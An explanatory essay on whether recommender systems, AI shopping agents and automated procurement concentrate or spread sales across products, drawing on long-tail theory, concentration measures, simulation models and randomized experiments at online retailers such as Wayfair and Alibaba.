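# Do Algorithmic Intermediaries Narrow or Widen the Range of Products That Survive?

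## What it means for a market to narrow or widen

An algorithmic intermediary is software that selects, ranks or buys products on behalf of a buyer or a platform. Such software now influences which products many customers come across. A market can narrow as a result if buyers concentrate their spending on fewer products, or if fewer producers earn enough to stay in business. People often treat evidence of the first as proof of the second, although either can happen without the other.

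The most familiar intermediary is the recommender system, which predicts what a user will like and shows it, as Amazon does with its row of books that other customers also bought. The user still chooses. An AI shopping agent goes further, using a language model to compare products and pick or buy one for a person. If someone asks for a quiet dishwasher under a certain price, the agent suggests one model or orders it. Automated procurement does similar work for firms and public bodies, choosing suppliers, negotiating or placing orders.

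Exposure means how often a product is shown to possible buyers or included in an agent's comparison. Recommenders and agents differ in what happens to the products they pass over. A product far down a recommender's list still has some chance of a sale, because the shopper can scroll on, search or ignore the list. If an agent returns a single dishwasher and the buyer accepts it, every other dishwasher loses that sale. In procurement, one such decision can determine a small supplier's sales for a whole year.

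### The long tail and the superstar

Anderson's *The Long Tail* (*Wired*, October 2004) begins with the cost of shelf space. An average cinema would not show a film unless it drew at least 1,500 people over two weeks, and an average record shop had to sell two copies of a CD a year to pay for the half inch of shelf it took up. Customers also had to live nearby, so a film with half a million potential viewers across a country might have too few in any one town. An online catalogue removes both limits. Listing a slow seller costs the shop almost nothing, so the shop can list everything, and many small sales add up to a large market. The name comes from the shape of the sales curve when products are ranked by popularity, with a tall head of hits followed by a very long, low tail.

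Anderson did not think unlimited shelf space was enough. The website MP3.com let any band upload its music, but most struggling bands still found no new audience, because the site had few hits to attract listeners and give them a familiar place to start. Anderson thought recommendations could lead people from what they knew to what they did not, and so "drive demand down the Long Tail". His main example is *Touching the Void*, a mountaineering book from 1988 that had nearly gone out of print when Jon Krakauer's *Into Thin Air* became a bestseller. Amazon's software suggested the older book to Krakauer's readers, and it ended up outselling the newer one by more than two to one. A new edition, bookshop displays and a film also helped. Because the older book became a bestseller itself, the example shows an obscure product finding buyers, which is not quite the same as demand spreading across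 more products.

The economist Sherwin Rosen had earlier set out the opposite expectation in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981). Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, summarizes Rosen's view that stars are more talented than their rivals, but that the differences in success are far greater than the differences in talent. According to the summary in Tan and Netessine (2013), *Is Tom Cruise Threatened?*, two conditions produce this gap. The first is imperfect substitution, which means that a listener does not regard two mediocre recordings as a replacement for one excellent one. The second is joint consumption, which means that any number of people can enjoy the same recording, so the best performer can serve the whole market. On this reasoning, better access hurts the second-best performers. If a local band has an audience partly because listeners can't easily hear a better band, it loses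 that advantage when a service makes the better band available to everyone.

Much of the disagreement depends on how far tastes differ. If buyers mostly agree on what is best, an intermediary that finds the best product for each of them will direct them all to the same products. Anderson believed that everyone's taste departs from the mainstream somewhere, and that hits owed much of their popularity to marketing and limited shelf space. Tan and Netessine also cite a social motive from work by Robert Frank and Philip Cook: people like to watch and listen to the same things as others so that they have something in common to talk about. Easier search would not weaken that motive.

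Both forces can operate at once. *Long Tails vs. Superstars* (Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith, 2010) attributes both effects to the same information technology. If the best-selling products (the head) and the rarely selling ones (the long tail) both gain share, the moderate sellers between them (the middle tail) lose it. Marginal Revolution's *Has "The Long Tail" been refuted?* (2008) suggested that this was arguably happening. These groups have no standard cut-offs, and the outcome of more than one argument has depended on the cut-off chosen.

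### Four measures and a shop

Suppose a shop lists five products, which sell 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 units in a month. The simplest measures are the top product's share, here 50%, and the number of products that sell at all, here five.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares. For this shop it is 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.15² + 0.1² + 0.05² = 0.325. A value of 1 means that one product has the whole market, and *n* equally popular products give 1/*n*, so this shop is about as concentrated as a market with three equally popular products. Squaring gives most of the weight to the best-selling products, and the top product alone contributes 0.25 of the 0.325.

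*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) uses the Gini coefficient, which is better known as a measure of income inequality. It is calculated from the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of sales that comes from the lowest-selling 20% of products, the lowest-selling 40%, and so on. If all products sell equally, the curve is a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the total area under the diagonal. It is 0 when all products sell equally and approaches 1 when a few products account for nearly all sales. In the example shop it is 0.40.

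Now the shop lists five more products, and nobody buys any of them.

| Measure | Five products listed | Ten products listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the top product | 50% | 50% |
| Number of products sold | 5 | 5 |
| HHI | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Gini coefficient, all listed products | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Share of the top 20% of listed products | 50% | 70% |

The last two measures indicate a much more concentrated market, even though no customer has done anything differently. Fleder and Hosanagar therefore separate product variety, which is how many products a firm offers, from sales diversity, which is how sales are spread across those products.

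The long-tail debate has the same difficulty. Anderson's 2007 post *The beginner's guide to critiquing the Long Tail* gives figures for Netflix, then mainly a DVD rental service. As its catalogue grew from 4,000 titles to more than 70,000, the top 100 films fell from 27% of rentals to 17%. But the top 100 also fell from 2.5% of the catalogue to about 0.1%, so a comparison by percentage of titles could suggest growing concentration, a reading Anderson called a statistical error.

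Tan and Netessine disagree. The top 20% is one film when people can choose among five and 100 films when they can choose among 500, and it is not obvious that "the hits" should mean a single title in both cases. In Netflix ratings from 2000 to 2005, demand for hits fell if hits were defined as a fixed number of top titles but rose if they were defined as a fixed percentage. Tan and Netessine counted only titles with current ratings, so unsold stock cannot explain the difference.

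Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School, Anderson's best-known critic, also used percentages. In data from the music service Rhapsody, the top 1% of tracks drew 32% of all plays. Marginal Revolution quotes Anderson's answer that 1% of a million tracks is 10,000, as many as a typical Wal-Mart stocked. Techdirt's *Selling To The Long Tail Doesn't Mean You Ignore The Hits* explains that Anderson preferred to start the tail where physical shops' inventory ended. Percentages suit questions about inequality among products, but fixed numbers seem better for judging how many products find an audience, since they do not change when other titles arrive.

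### One listener's range and the whole market's

Individual diversity is how varied one person's consumption is. Aggregate diversity is how widely total demand spreads across products. They can move in opposite directions.

A market can widen even as each person's listening narrows. If four listeners each play the same two hits equally often, each hit has half of all plays, and the HHI is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If each listener plays only one niche title the next month, and no two choose the same one, individual variety falls from two titles to one. But four titles now have a quarter of the plays each, so the HHI drops to 0.25.

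Reversing the months produces the situation that worried Fleder and Hosanagar. Every listener goes from one title to two and can truthfully report a discovery, but they have all discovered the same things. Reports from satisfied users therefore cannot show whether a recommender narrows or widens the market. In the extreme case, called algorithmic monoculture, many decision makers rely on the same or similar models and so make the same choices. A thousand shoppers who put the same request to one agent could all be recommended the same product, even if it is a sensible choice for each of them.

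Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023) note in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* that "aggregate diversity" in computer science often means the fraction of a catalogue that appears in users' recommendation lists. This measures exposure rather than sales, and a system could show every product to somebody while sales were still concentrated on ten of them.

### A falling share and a surviving seller

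A producer's viability threshold is the sales or revenue it needs to stay in the market. Suppose a niche seller makes 100 sales in a market of 10,000 and needs 105 to continue. An intermediary arrives, the market grows to 13,000 sales, and the seller's sales rise to 110. Its share has fallen from 1.0% to about 0.85% because other sellers' sales grew faster, but it now sells enough to stay open when it would otherwise have closed.

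A seller can also gain market share and still fail. If the market shrinks to 8,000 and the seller's sales fall to 90, its share rises to about 1.1%, but it goes out of business. The HHI and the Gini coefficient use only relative sales, so neither shows whether a market is growing or shrinking. Evidence on survival has to come from comparing absolute sales or revenue with costs.

Anderson's threshold of two CDs a year is how many copies a shop needed to sell to keep a record on the shelf. Online that threshold falls almost to zero, but a musician still cannot live on two sales a year. Anderson remarks that much of the tail is older material that has already earned back its cost or been written off. A catalogue can therefore grow every year without supporting many people who make new things.

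### How a recommender comes to favour hits

The method at the centre of the dispute is collaborative filtering: recommending items to a person because people with similar histories chose them. In its basic form the software finds customers whose past purchases overlap with yours, counts what else they bought, and shows you the most common items. It needs no information about what a book is about. (Content-based systems work the other way, matching author, genre or other features to things you have liked.)

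Fleder and Hosanagar point out that a filter that counts purchases cannot recommend an item with too little history, even if customers would have rated it highly. This is the cold-start problem, and it affects new sellers as well as new products. Popularity bias is the broader tendency to favour popular items because the system has more data on them. A novel that six readers loved will usually be recommended less often than one that six thousand readers fairly liked, because any customer's neighbours will include more readers of the second novel.

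Klimashevskaia and colleagues describe how the bias can reinforce itself. Items near the top of a list get more attention and therefore more purchases. The company then trains the system on those purchases, which makes it more likely to rank the same items highly. Some inequality exists even without this loop because some products are better, cheaper or more heavily advertised, which Klimashevskaia and colleagues call natural bias. Researchers disagree about when favoring popular items becomes objectionable. Some call any emphasis on popular items a bias, while others use the word only when a system recommends those items more often than their popularity warrants. Klimashevskaia and colleagues would reserve it for cases in which the emphasis limits the system's value or harms someone. That seems sensible, because a bestseller can also be the right recommendation, particularly for a new user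 the system has no information about.

### Compared with what?

Whether an algorithm narrows a market depends on how buyers would otherwise have chosen products. Fleder and Hosanagar define a recommender as having a concentration bias if the Gini coefficient is higher with it than without it, all else equal. In their simulations, the coefficient was 0.72 with no recommender, 0.81 with a standard collaborative filter and 0.85 with a list of the five top sellers. The filter therefore concentrates demand compared with no recommender but spreads it compared with a bestseller list.

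*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that compare personalised recommenders with baselines that include no recommendations, bestsellers, random picks and, for news, the choices of human editors. Comparing with no recommendations shows what would happen if a platform switched the feature off, while comparing with a bestseller list isolates the effect of personalisation. A company deciding on an upgrade would naturally compare the new algorithm with the old one, but two algorithms can produce similar results that are both very different from those of a shop with neither.

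A fair comparison with a human shopkeeper is the hardest to make, because moving from a shop to a website changes both the adviser and the size of the stock. A shopkeeper, unlike a bestseller list, might recommend an odd favourite, but could only recommend what fitted in the shop. Fleder and Hosanagar hold the stock fixed, while Anderson's argument depends on its growth, so he could be right about the internet even if they are right about recommenders. For an AI shopping agent, the realistic comparison is usually with a person who already uses a search engine and a recommender.

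Even in a randomised experiment, the control group is not a perfectly clean baseline. Pappalardo and colleagues warn that the choices of people who receive recommendations also influence people in the control group. If recipients' purchases push a book up the public sales ranking, the control group sees that ranking too, so the measured difference between the groups can be smaller than the recommender's effect on the market.

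## Economic models and simulations of recommendation

A shop's sales records cannot show what the same customers would have bought under a different recommender. Economists and computer scientists therefore model how buyers choose and how the software decides what to show, then change one thing at a time. Pappalardo and colleagues note that anyone can rerun a simulation from the same starting conditions, but that its results depend on strong assumptions and may not match a real market. The models below disagree mostly because they make different assumptions.

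### Early luck in a market with two products

Fleder and Hosanagar begin with two products, white and black, and a stream of similar customers who each buy one. Without advice, a customer buys white with probability *p*. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more so far, or tosses a coin if they are level. With probability *r* the customer takes the recommendation, and otherwise sticks to their own choice. The chance that the next customer buys white is therefore:

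- *p*(1 − *r*) if black is ahead
- *p*(1 − *r*) + *r*/2 if the two are level
- *p*(1 − *r*) + *r* if white is ahead

In Fleder and Hosanagar's example, *p* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.5, so a customer buys white with probability 35% when white trails in sales, 60% when sales are level, and 85% when white leads. Sales start level, at one each. After two customers, white is two sales ahead with probability 51% (0.60 × 0.85), black is two ahead with probability 26% (0.40 × 0.65), and otherwise they are level again.

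The first few sales can decide which product leads permanently. White has about a 29% chance of ever catching up from two sales behind, while black has about a 3% chance. Fleder and Hosanagar prove that one product eventually takes a lead it never loses. In this example, white ends up with 85% of sales in 73% of cases and 35% of sales in the other 27%.

When black wins, it gets 65% of sales even though only 30% of customers would have chosen it unaided. This market is slightly less concentrated than one without recommendations, with an HHI of 0.545 rather than 0.58, so a lower HHI can accompany worse matches. When white wins, the HHI rises to 0.745. Averaged over both outcomes, concentration goes up, as it does for most values of *p* and *r*.

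Black cannot win if customers strongly prefer white and the recommender is weak. With *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.25, white always ends up with about 93% of the market. With *p* = 0.55 and *r* = 0.75, either product can win, and the winner takes at least 86% of a market that would have split almost evenly without the recommender.

Every customer in the model already knows both products, so recommendations cannot help anyone discover a new one. Fleder and Hosanagar therefore also ran a simulation in which customers start out unaware of most of the catalogue.

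### How a buyer can discover more while the market concentrates

The simulation places 50 customers and 50 products on a map, where closer products suit a customer better. Customers know many of the mainstream products in the centre and a few near themselves. A recommendation makes the customer permanently aware of a product and temporarily more tempted to buy it.

Fleder and Hosanagar tested a version of collaborative filtering that penalizes products for being popular, which people in the industry had told them was common practice. The Gini coefficient of sales still rose in 83% of the runs, and from 0.72 to 0.74 on average. Sales became more concentrated even though the average customer knew more products (6.8, up from 6.0) and bought more different ones (1.83, up from 1.67), because the software could only recommend what other customers had already bought. The standard filter, which has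 no popularity penalty, also introduced people to new products, but they bought a narrower range than before.

The temptation effect causes most of the increase in concentration. When Fleder and Hosanagar switched it off, so that recommendations only informed people, the Gini coefficient rose by 1.4% with the standard filter and fell by 1.4% with the markdown. Anderson's hope that better information would spread demand therefore held in one version of the simulation, though the effect was small. Fleder and Hosanagar doubt that a shop can show people a product without also influencing them.

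### Cheaper search and the squeezed middle

Fleder and Hosanagar keep the products fixed, but real sellers redesign theirs when the market changes. In *Search, Design, and Market Structure*, Bar-Isaac, Caruana and Cuñat (2012) let each seller choose a design on a scale from broad (nobody minds it) to niche (some buyers love it and others loathe it). Buyers visit sellers one at a time, in random order. Each visit has a small cost and reveals the product's price, its quality and how well it suits the buyer. Buyers stop when they find something good enough.

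In this model, the most profitable design is always either the broadest or the most niche. Sellers with an advantage in quality or cost choose the broadest design, because almost any visitor might buy. Disadvantaged sellers choose the most niche design, because a visitor will only accept a worse or more expensive product if they love it. When search gets easier, buyers become pickier and more sellers move to niche designs.

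Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 buyers and ten equally good sellers. Half of the visitors to a broad seller buy, compared with a quarter of the visitors to a niche seller, which charges twice as much. With two niche sellers, each broad seller makes 111 sales and each niche seller makes 56. Then search gets easier, and four broad sellers switch to niche designs. Buyers now visit 2.9 sellers on average instead of 2.2, so every seller gets more visitors. The four remaining broad sellers make 143 sales each, and the six niche sellers make 71 each. The hits and the two original niche sellers all sell more than before, but the four sellers that switched have dropped from 111 sales to 71. These four are the squeezed middle described in the long-tail debate.

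Those four are nevertheless better off, although their sales alone would suggest they were in trouble. At double the price, 71 sales bring in as much as 143 did before, and production costs nothing in the model.

The rise in profits depends on the sellers being similar. Bar-Isaac and colleagues find that if some sellers are much better than others, easier search intensifies price competition and reduces the industry's total profit. They also find that if every seller keeps the same design, easier search generally helps the stars but not the tail, as Rosen's argument would suggest. They expect long tails in markets where designs can vary widely and quality differs little. Books fit that description better than travel agencies or car dealers, which often sell the same things as their rivals.

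### What recommendations do to concentration and prices

Buyers in that model never know which seller to try next. A recommender gives them a good place to start, rather than making each visit easier. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024) call this guidance personalised prominence in *Artificial intelligence recommendations*. Easier search leads buyers to compare more products, which should make sellers compete harder. A good suggestion leads them to compare fewer, so it might not have that effect.

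The same team, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, tested this in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithmic Recommendation and Competition* (2025) by running a realistic collaborative filter on invented buyers and products. The filter receives a table of buyers' product ratings with only about 1.2% of the cells filled in. It estimates the rest and recommends to each buyer the product it predicts they will like best. The buyer can accept it or keep searching at a cost. In the comparison market, the same buyers search at random without recommendations.

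The results depend on whether products differ mainly in ways that are a matter of taste, so buyers disagree about which is best, or mainly in quality, so they agree.

| Change compared with unaided search | Mainly taste | Both | Mainly quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HHI | +100% | +215% | +153% |
| Share of central (mainstream) products | +21% | +141% | +72% |
| Share of peripheral (niche) products | −21% | −16% | −38% |
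| Benefit to buyers, before prices change | +1.2% | +2.7% | +5.8% |

Percentage changes in the HHI can sound more dramatic than they are. With 25 equal-sized products, the HHI is 0.04. Doubling it to 0.08 still leaves the market as spread out as one with 12 or 13 equal-sized products. The baseline also has no bestseller lists. Even so, the direction is the same in all three columns, and niche products lose share even when tastes differ most. Calzolari and colleagues gave the filter the correct model of preferences, so they attribute the bias to estimating that model from too few ratings.

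When sellers could set prices in the model, average prices rose by 7% to 15%, with the largest increases where products differ mainly in taste. A buyer who arrives through a recommendation usually values the product more than a random visitor would, so the seller can charge more. The higher prices cancel most of the benefit of better matching and can leave buyers slightly worse off. A niche seller would not necessarily gain either. If its sales fell by 21% and it raised its price by 15%, its revenue would still be about 9% lower.

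As the filter gets more information, matches improve but prices also rise, so the benefit to buyers first grows and then shrinks. When Calvano and colleagues made the platform recommend the same products to everyone, prices fell, but matches became so much worse that buyers lost overall. *AI, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition*, a 2026 seminar abstract by Calvano, concludes that recommenders probably still benefit buyers on balance.

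The recommendations in these price simulations do not depend on price. If an AI shopping agent ranked products by value for money, a seller that raised its price could lose its recommendation, so the simulated price increases might shrink or disappear.

### Systems trained on behaviour they caused

In Fleder and Hosanagar's two-product model, the effect on concentration comes entirely from feedback. Calzolari and colleagues measured how much a feedback loop contributed to the increase in concentration they found. In one version the filter learned from ratings of randomly chosen products, and in another it learned from ratings that buyers gave after following its earlier recommendations. Most of the increase occurred with the random ratings, and the loop raised concentration only slightly further.

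Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, give the feedback loop a larger role. They simulated 100 users, with ten new items arriving at each step. At each step, each user chose one item based on how good it looked and how high it was listed, with the tenth item getting about 16% of the weight of the first. They trained some systems once, after 50 steps, and retrained others at every step on all the data so far. For comparison, they included a random recommender and an ideal one with access to users' true preferences.

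The ideal recommender is a useful baseline because people with similar tastes should end up with similar items. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation toolkit that includes a version of the same experiment, describes the concern as similarity beyond what perfect recommendations would produce. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt found such excess similarity, and it grew with repeated retraining, without a matching gain in how much users liked what they got. The users served worst were also pushed furthest towards everyone else's choices. Users in this simulation know, on average, 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it, so the effect comes almost entirely from the order of the list rather than from users' uncertainty about what they like.

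The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Chaney and colleagues mainly track how alike users become, and they point out that two systems can make users equally alike while spreading consumption over items quite differently. Calzolari and colleagues track market shares. Their result implies that a platform's recommender could concentrate sales if it had too few ratings, even if its past recommendations had not influenced any of them.

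### Producers who adapt to the algorithm

Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt's *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022) models how producers decide what content to make. Content has several qualities, such as how funny or informative a video is, and users weight these qualities differently. The platform shows each user the item that scores highest by that user's weights. Producers choose how much of each quality to provide, at a cost that rises with the amount, and earn money from each user who sees their work.

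This model can produce two kinds of market. If users want roughly the same mixture, or if being good at everything is cheap, producers all make the same kind of thing and compete until nobody makes a profit. If tastes differ enough and being good at everything is expensive, producers specialise in different genres, face fewer direct rivals and can make a profit. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt rightly regard this profit as a sign of weaker competition, but it can also help producers stay in business.

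However, the platform in the model knows everyone's tastes perfectly. Specialists are rewarded only because the software reliably finds the people who will like their work. With ratings data as sparse as Calzolari and colleagues used, some of those people would presumably be shown something mainstream instead, and specialists would be rewarded less. This model and the others above also fix the number of producers, so none of them can show a seller going out of business.

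### A better shared algorithm can leave every buyer worse off

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's 2021 paper *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* studies a problem on the buyers' side, using hiring as its example. Several firms choose from the same pool of candidates, and each can rank them using either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to all of the firms. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the firms can end up with worse hires than if the algorithm had never existed, even if it is more accurate than any evaluator and every firm does best by adopting it.

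The same thing can happen when firms buy services. Suppose two firms each need a contractor and three contractors bid. One is good, two are useless, and each can take only one job. The firms choose in random order. A firm's own assessor ranks the good contractor first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm is more accurate, ranking the good contractor first 65% of the time, second 20% and last 15%.

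If both firms use their own assessors, the first to choose hires the good contractor 60% of the time. If it hires a useless one instead, only two contractors are left, and the other firm makes a fresh judgement and picks the good one 70% of the time. One of the firms therefore hires the good contractor in 60% + (40% × 70%) = 88% of cases. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on the same list, which include the good contractor 85% of the time.

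Each firm's own chance of getting the good contractor, allowing for the random order, looks like this:

| | Other firm uses its assessor | Other firm uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm uses its own assessor | 44% | 42.25% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 42.5% |

Whatever the other firm does, each firm has a slightly better chance of hiring the good contractor if it uses the algorithm. So both adopt it, and each firm's chance falls from 44% to 42.5%. The good contractor also loses, going without work 15% of the time instead of 12%. Both results are worse because there is no longer a second opinion to catch some of the first firm's mistakes.

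The numbers are small, and a much more accurate algorithm would beat the assessors even when shared. The result also depends on the contractor being unable to take both jobs. If it could, neither firm would care what the other had chosen, and each would want the most accurate ranking. So the result applies to staff, builders and flats, but not to songs or e-books.

### What decides the direction

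In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) found that the effect of ratings depended on whether buyers' tastes differed. Participants in their online experiment earned money by choosing well, with or without ratings from earlier buyers. When the same product was best for everyone, ratings raised earnings. When the best product depended on a buyer's type, ratings left average earnings unchanged but shifted money towards whichever type the early ratings had happened to favour. Chance also shaped outcomes in Fleder and Hosanagar's two-product market, but here it determined which type of buyer benefited.

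Varied tastes help niche products only if the recommender can detect them, which depends on data. Suppose 10% of people want a niche product, the other 90% want a mainstream one, and the recommender has a test for telling them apart. If the test is right 80% of the time for both groups, it labels 26% of people as niche buyers, but most of those (18 of the 26) are mainstream buyers labelled by mistake. The recommender then does best by ignoring the test, and the niche product gets no recommendations. If the test is right 95% of the time, most of the people it labels as niche buyers are niche buyers, and the niche product gets 14% of recommendations, which is more than the 10% of people who want it.

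Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, shows that a product suited to a minority can get anywhere from no recommendations to twice the minority's share of the population, depending on the kind of error. If errors are normally distributed with the same spread for both groups, the product's share of recommendations falls as the errors grow. For example, if the two groups' average scores are one unit apart and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, a product for 10% of people gets about 6% of recommendations. Haupt also states that errors that treat both groups alike can never lift the product above the minority's share. That seems too strong, because the 95% test treats both groups alike and gives 14%.

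A platform can improve its data by exploring, which means sometimes showing products it knows little about. In the extreme case, simulated by Fleder and Hosanagar, always recommending the worst-selling product cut the Gini coefficient from 0.72 to 0.45. Always recommending the middle-selling product cut it to 0.61. *Supplier competition on subscription-based platforms in the presence of recommender systems* (Castellini, Fletcher and colleagues, 2023) finds that more exploration weakens the tendency towards a few winners but makes recommendations less relevant in the short run. This trade-off is awkward for a platform because its users notice the worse suggestions immediately, while much of the benefit goes later to sellers who were not yet known.

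Limited capacity and higher prices can also keep sales from concentrating on a few sellers. A restaurant with forty seats cannot serve everyone an app sends to it, so some diners eat elsewhere whatever the ranking. If a popular seller raises its price, some of its customers will try a cheaper rival. Neither limit applies on a flat-fee music service, where songs cannot sell out and popular tracks cost no more to play than unpopular ones.

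## Randomised experiments in online shops

In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, collaborative filtering concentrated sales more than no recommender did but less than a bestseller list did. Online shops can test both comparisons on real customers by randomly choosing which version of a page each visitor sees. The results mostly agree with the simulation, although the shops used very different software, some of it more than ten years old.

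### Recommendations against no recommendations

In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2019) studied the Canadian website of one of the top five retailers in North America. For two weeks in August 2013, about 10% of visitors saw a panel of products that buyers of the current item had also bought. Another 10% saw a panel of products that people viewing the item had also viewed, and the rest saw no panel. The 2017 manuscript of the study covers 82,290 products and 1,138,238 visitors, of whom 16,774 bought something.

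Both panels used collaborative filtering, and both made sales more concentrated. The main analysis groups products into narrow types, such as speakers or desktop computers. With the purchase-based panel, the Gini coefficient of sales across these types rose from 0.68 to 0.80 in home and pets and from 0.71 to 0.81 in toys, but stayed at 0.74 in clothing. The increase was statistically significant in seven of the shop's 16 departments, compared with four for the view-based panel. Lee and Hosanagar also measured concentration across individual products instead of types, and it rose significantly in every department.

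The purchase-based panel had the larger effect overall, but when compared directly, the two panels differed significantly in only one department. Only about 2,000 shoppers in each panel group bought anything, so moderate differences would have been hard to detect.

Individual shoppers' purchases did not become consistently narrower. In films, people who saw the purchase-based panel bought across more genres than the control group. But they branched out into the same genres. Their top genre, comedy, had a share 11 percentage points higher than action had as the top genre in the control group.

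A companion trial from the same month may help explain why popular products gained most. In *When do Recommender Systems Work the Best?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2016) found that a purchase-based panel raised the proportion of product views that ended in a purchase by 5.9%. The increase was larger for products that were cheap or had many reviews. Products with many reviews have usually sold well, so recommendations may have worked best for products that were already popular.

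### Did niche products sell more?

Lee and Hosanagar also report that niche products' sales rose in absolute terms and that they lost share only because popular products' sales rose more. Purchases per buyer rose by 5% with the purchase-based panel, so a product type's share could fall from 1% to about 0.95% of the market without its sales falling. In films, where purchases rose by 35%, a genre could lose a quarter of its share and still sell as much as before.

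The distinction between sales and market share matters for survival. Lee and Hosanagar argue that higher sales help a small producer if they lower its cost per unit or pay for better equipment, but that a lower share hurts if it means fewer customers have the producer in mind.

However, the market shares in the 2017 manuscript fit poorly with the claim that niche sales rose. The table below combines the shares for the purchase-based panel with the 5% rise in purchases, setting the control group's total at 100.

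| Product types | Share without panel | Share with panel | Purchases without panel | Purchases with panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-selling quarter | 81.5% | 84.0% | 81.5 | 88.2 |
| Other three quarters | 18.5% | 16.0% | 18.5 | 16.8 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100 | 105 |

On these figures, the less popular three quarters sold about 9% less with the panel. Lee and Hosanagar tested absolute sales separately by adding up purchases, starting with the least popular types, and that method may have grouped the types differently. They found a significant gain for the bottom half but give no percentage. The trial is therefore good evidence that niche products lost share, but much weaker evidence that they sold more.

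### Personalised rankings against bestseller lists

A shop can leave a recommendation panel off a product page, but it has to list thousands of dining chairs in some order. Experiments usually compare a personalised order with a bestseller list, and that comparison cannot show whether small sellers would do better with no algorithm at all.

The American furniture retailer Wayfair made this comparison with 9 million shoppers between January 2020 and December 2021. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) describes the results (Zuber works for Wayfair). Everyone saw bestseller rankings on their first visit. After that, one group saw rankings based on their own browsing, so someone who had clicked on blue chairs would find more blue chairs near the top.

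Personalisation changed the order of products far more than it changed what people bought. The 50 most popular dining chairs would have filled the top of a bestseller list, but their median position in the personalised rankings was 74, on the second page. Less popular chairs moved up by a median of 241 places. Yet the products the personalised group bought had earned only about 6% less before the trial than those the bestseller group bought.

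An experiment on the travel site Expedia suggests why such a large change in exposure had a modest effect on sales. Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, found that an option's position affected whether people looked at it, but not whether they bought it once they had looked. Ranking an unusual chair higher would therefore lead more shoppers to look at it without making those shoppers more likely to buy it.

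A small shift in total demand can matter a lot to a small seller. At Wayfair, sellers with below-median past revenue earned 20% more from the personalised group. Korganbekova and Zuber also grouped sellers by the number of products they offered, and found that revenue rose by between 30% and 87% for those with fewer products and by between 3% and 6% for those with more.

The size of these gains is uncertain. Korganbekova's slides on the same trial, *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, report revenue gains of 3.2% to 4.1% for less experienced sellers and 2.2% for moderately niche ones. The slides group sellers differently, so both sets of figures could be right, but they would have very different implications for a seller close to its viability threshold.

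Korganbekova and Zuber argue that shoppers also got better matches, because they were 10% less likely to return a product. That figure applies only to products the algorithm had selected for the shopper. Since shoppers decided whether to buy those products, the comparison is not fully random. The 2.3% rise in repeat purchases is somewhat better evidence.

Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied another large retailer's switch from bestseller rankings to personalised ones. Shoppers with personalised rankings searched and bought more. Using a model of shoppers' choices, Donnelly and colleagues inferred that the retailer's algorithm gave some weight to profitable products, but buyers still benefited substantially.

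Calvano and colleagues had expected good recommendations to make people compare fewer products, which would weaken competition between sellers. Wayfair's shoppers did use fewer filters and buy sooner, but shoppers at the other retailer, in the trial that Donnelly and colleagues studied, looked at more products.

### Recommendations without personal data

In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) reported an experiment with 555,800 customers of Alibaba, China's largest e-commerce platform. For some customers, the home page still recommended products but no longer used any personal data to choose the recommendations.

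The recommendations became much more concentrated. According to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun is a professor, the number of products on the home page fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 took up 90% of the slots. The value of sales fell by 90% for small and medium-sized sellers and by 79% for leading ones. If each group had started with half of the market, small and medium-sized sellers would have ended up with about a third of a much smaller market.

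*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a summary by the American business school USC Marshall, states that the change had no significant effect on large merchants. Large merchants lost less than small ones, but their 79% fall in these sales is hard to reconcile with that claim.

The experiment lasted only seven hours, as Korganbekova and Zuber point out, and customers who found nothing on the home page could use the search box or come back another day. These percentages are therefore a poor forecast of how a privacy law would affect a platform's total sales. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with the same number of customers. Those who received fewer recommendations in a category that interested them searched it more and used rarer search terms. Such searches could lead them to some of the niche products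 that the home page had stopped showing.

Privacy rules usually remove only some data. Korganbekova and Zuber simulated a browser policy that deletes a shopper's history after seven days without a visit. Small and niche sellers lost 8.6% of their revenue, while larger sellers lost almost nothing. The algorithm went back to favouring popular products because it had too little data on the others.

These findings are compatible with Lee and Hosanagar's. A small seller can lose market share when a shop introduces recommendations, and lose more when the shop makes them less personal. The Wayfair results suggest that small sellers would be worse off if a shop replaced its recommender with a bestseller list. Switching recommenders off may therefore fail to protect niche products, although the Canadian trial alone might seem to support doing so.

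Different control groups do not explain every disagreement, though. Matt and colleagues ran two trials in an online music store, both with a control group that received no recommendations. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users, items* (2024) reports that collaborative filtering increased sales diversity in the first trial and decreased it across the store in the second. In the second trial, bestseller recommendations did not change diversity and random ones increased it. The details of the software and the store evidently matter too.

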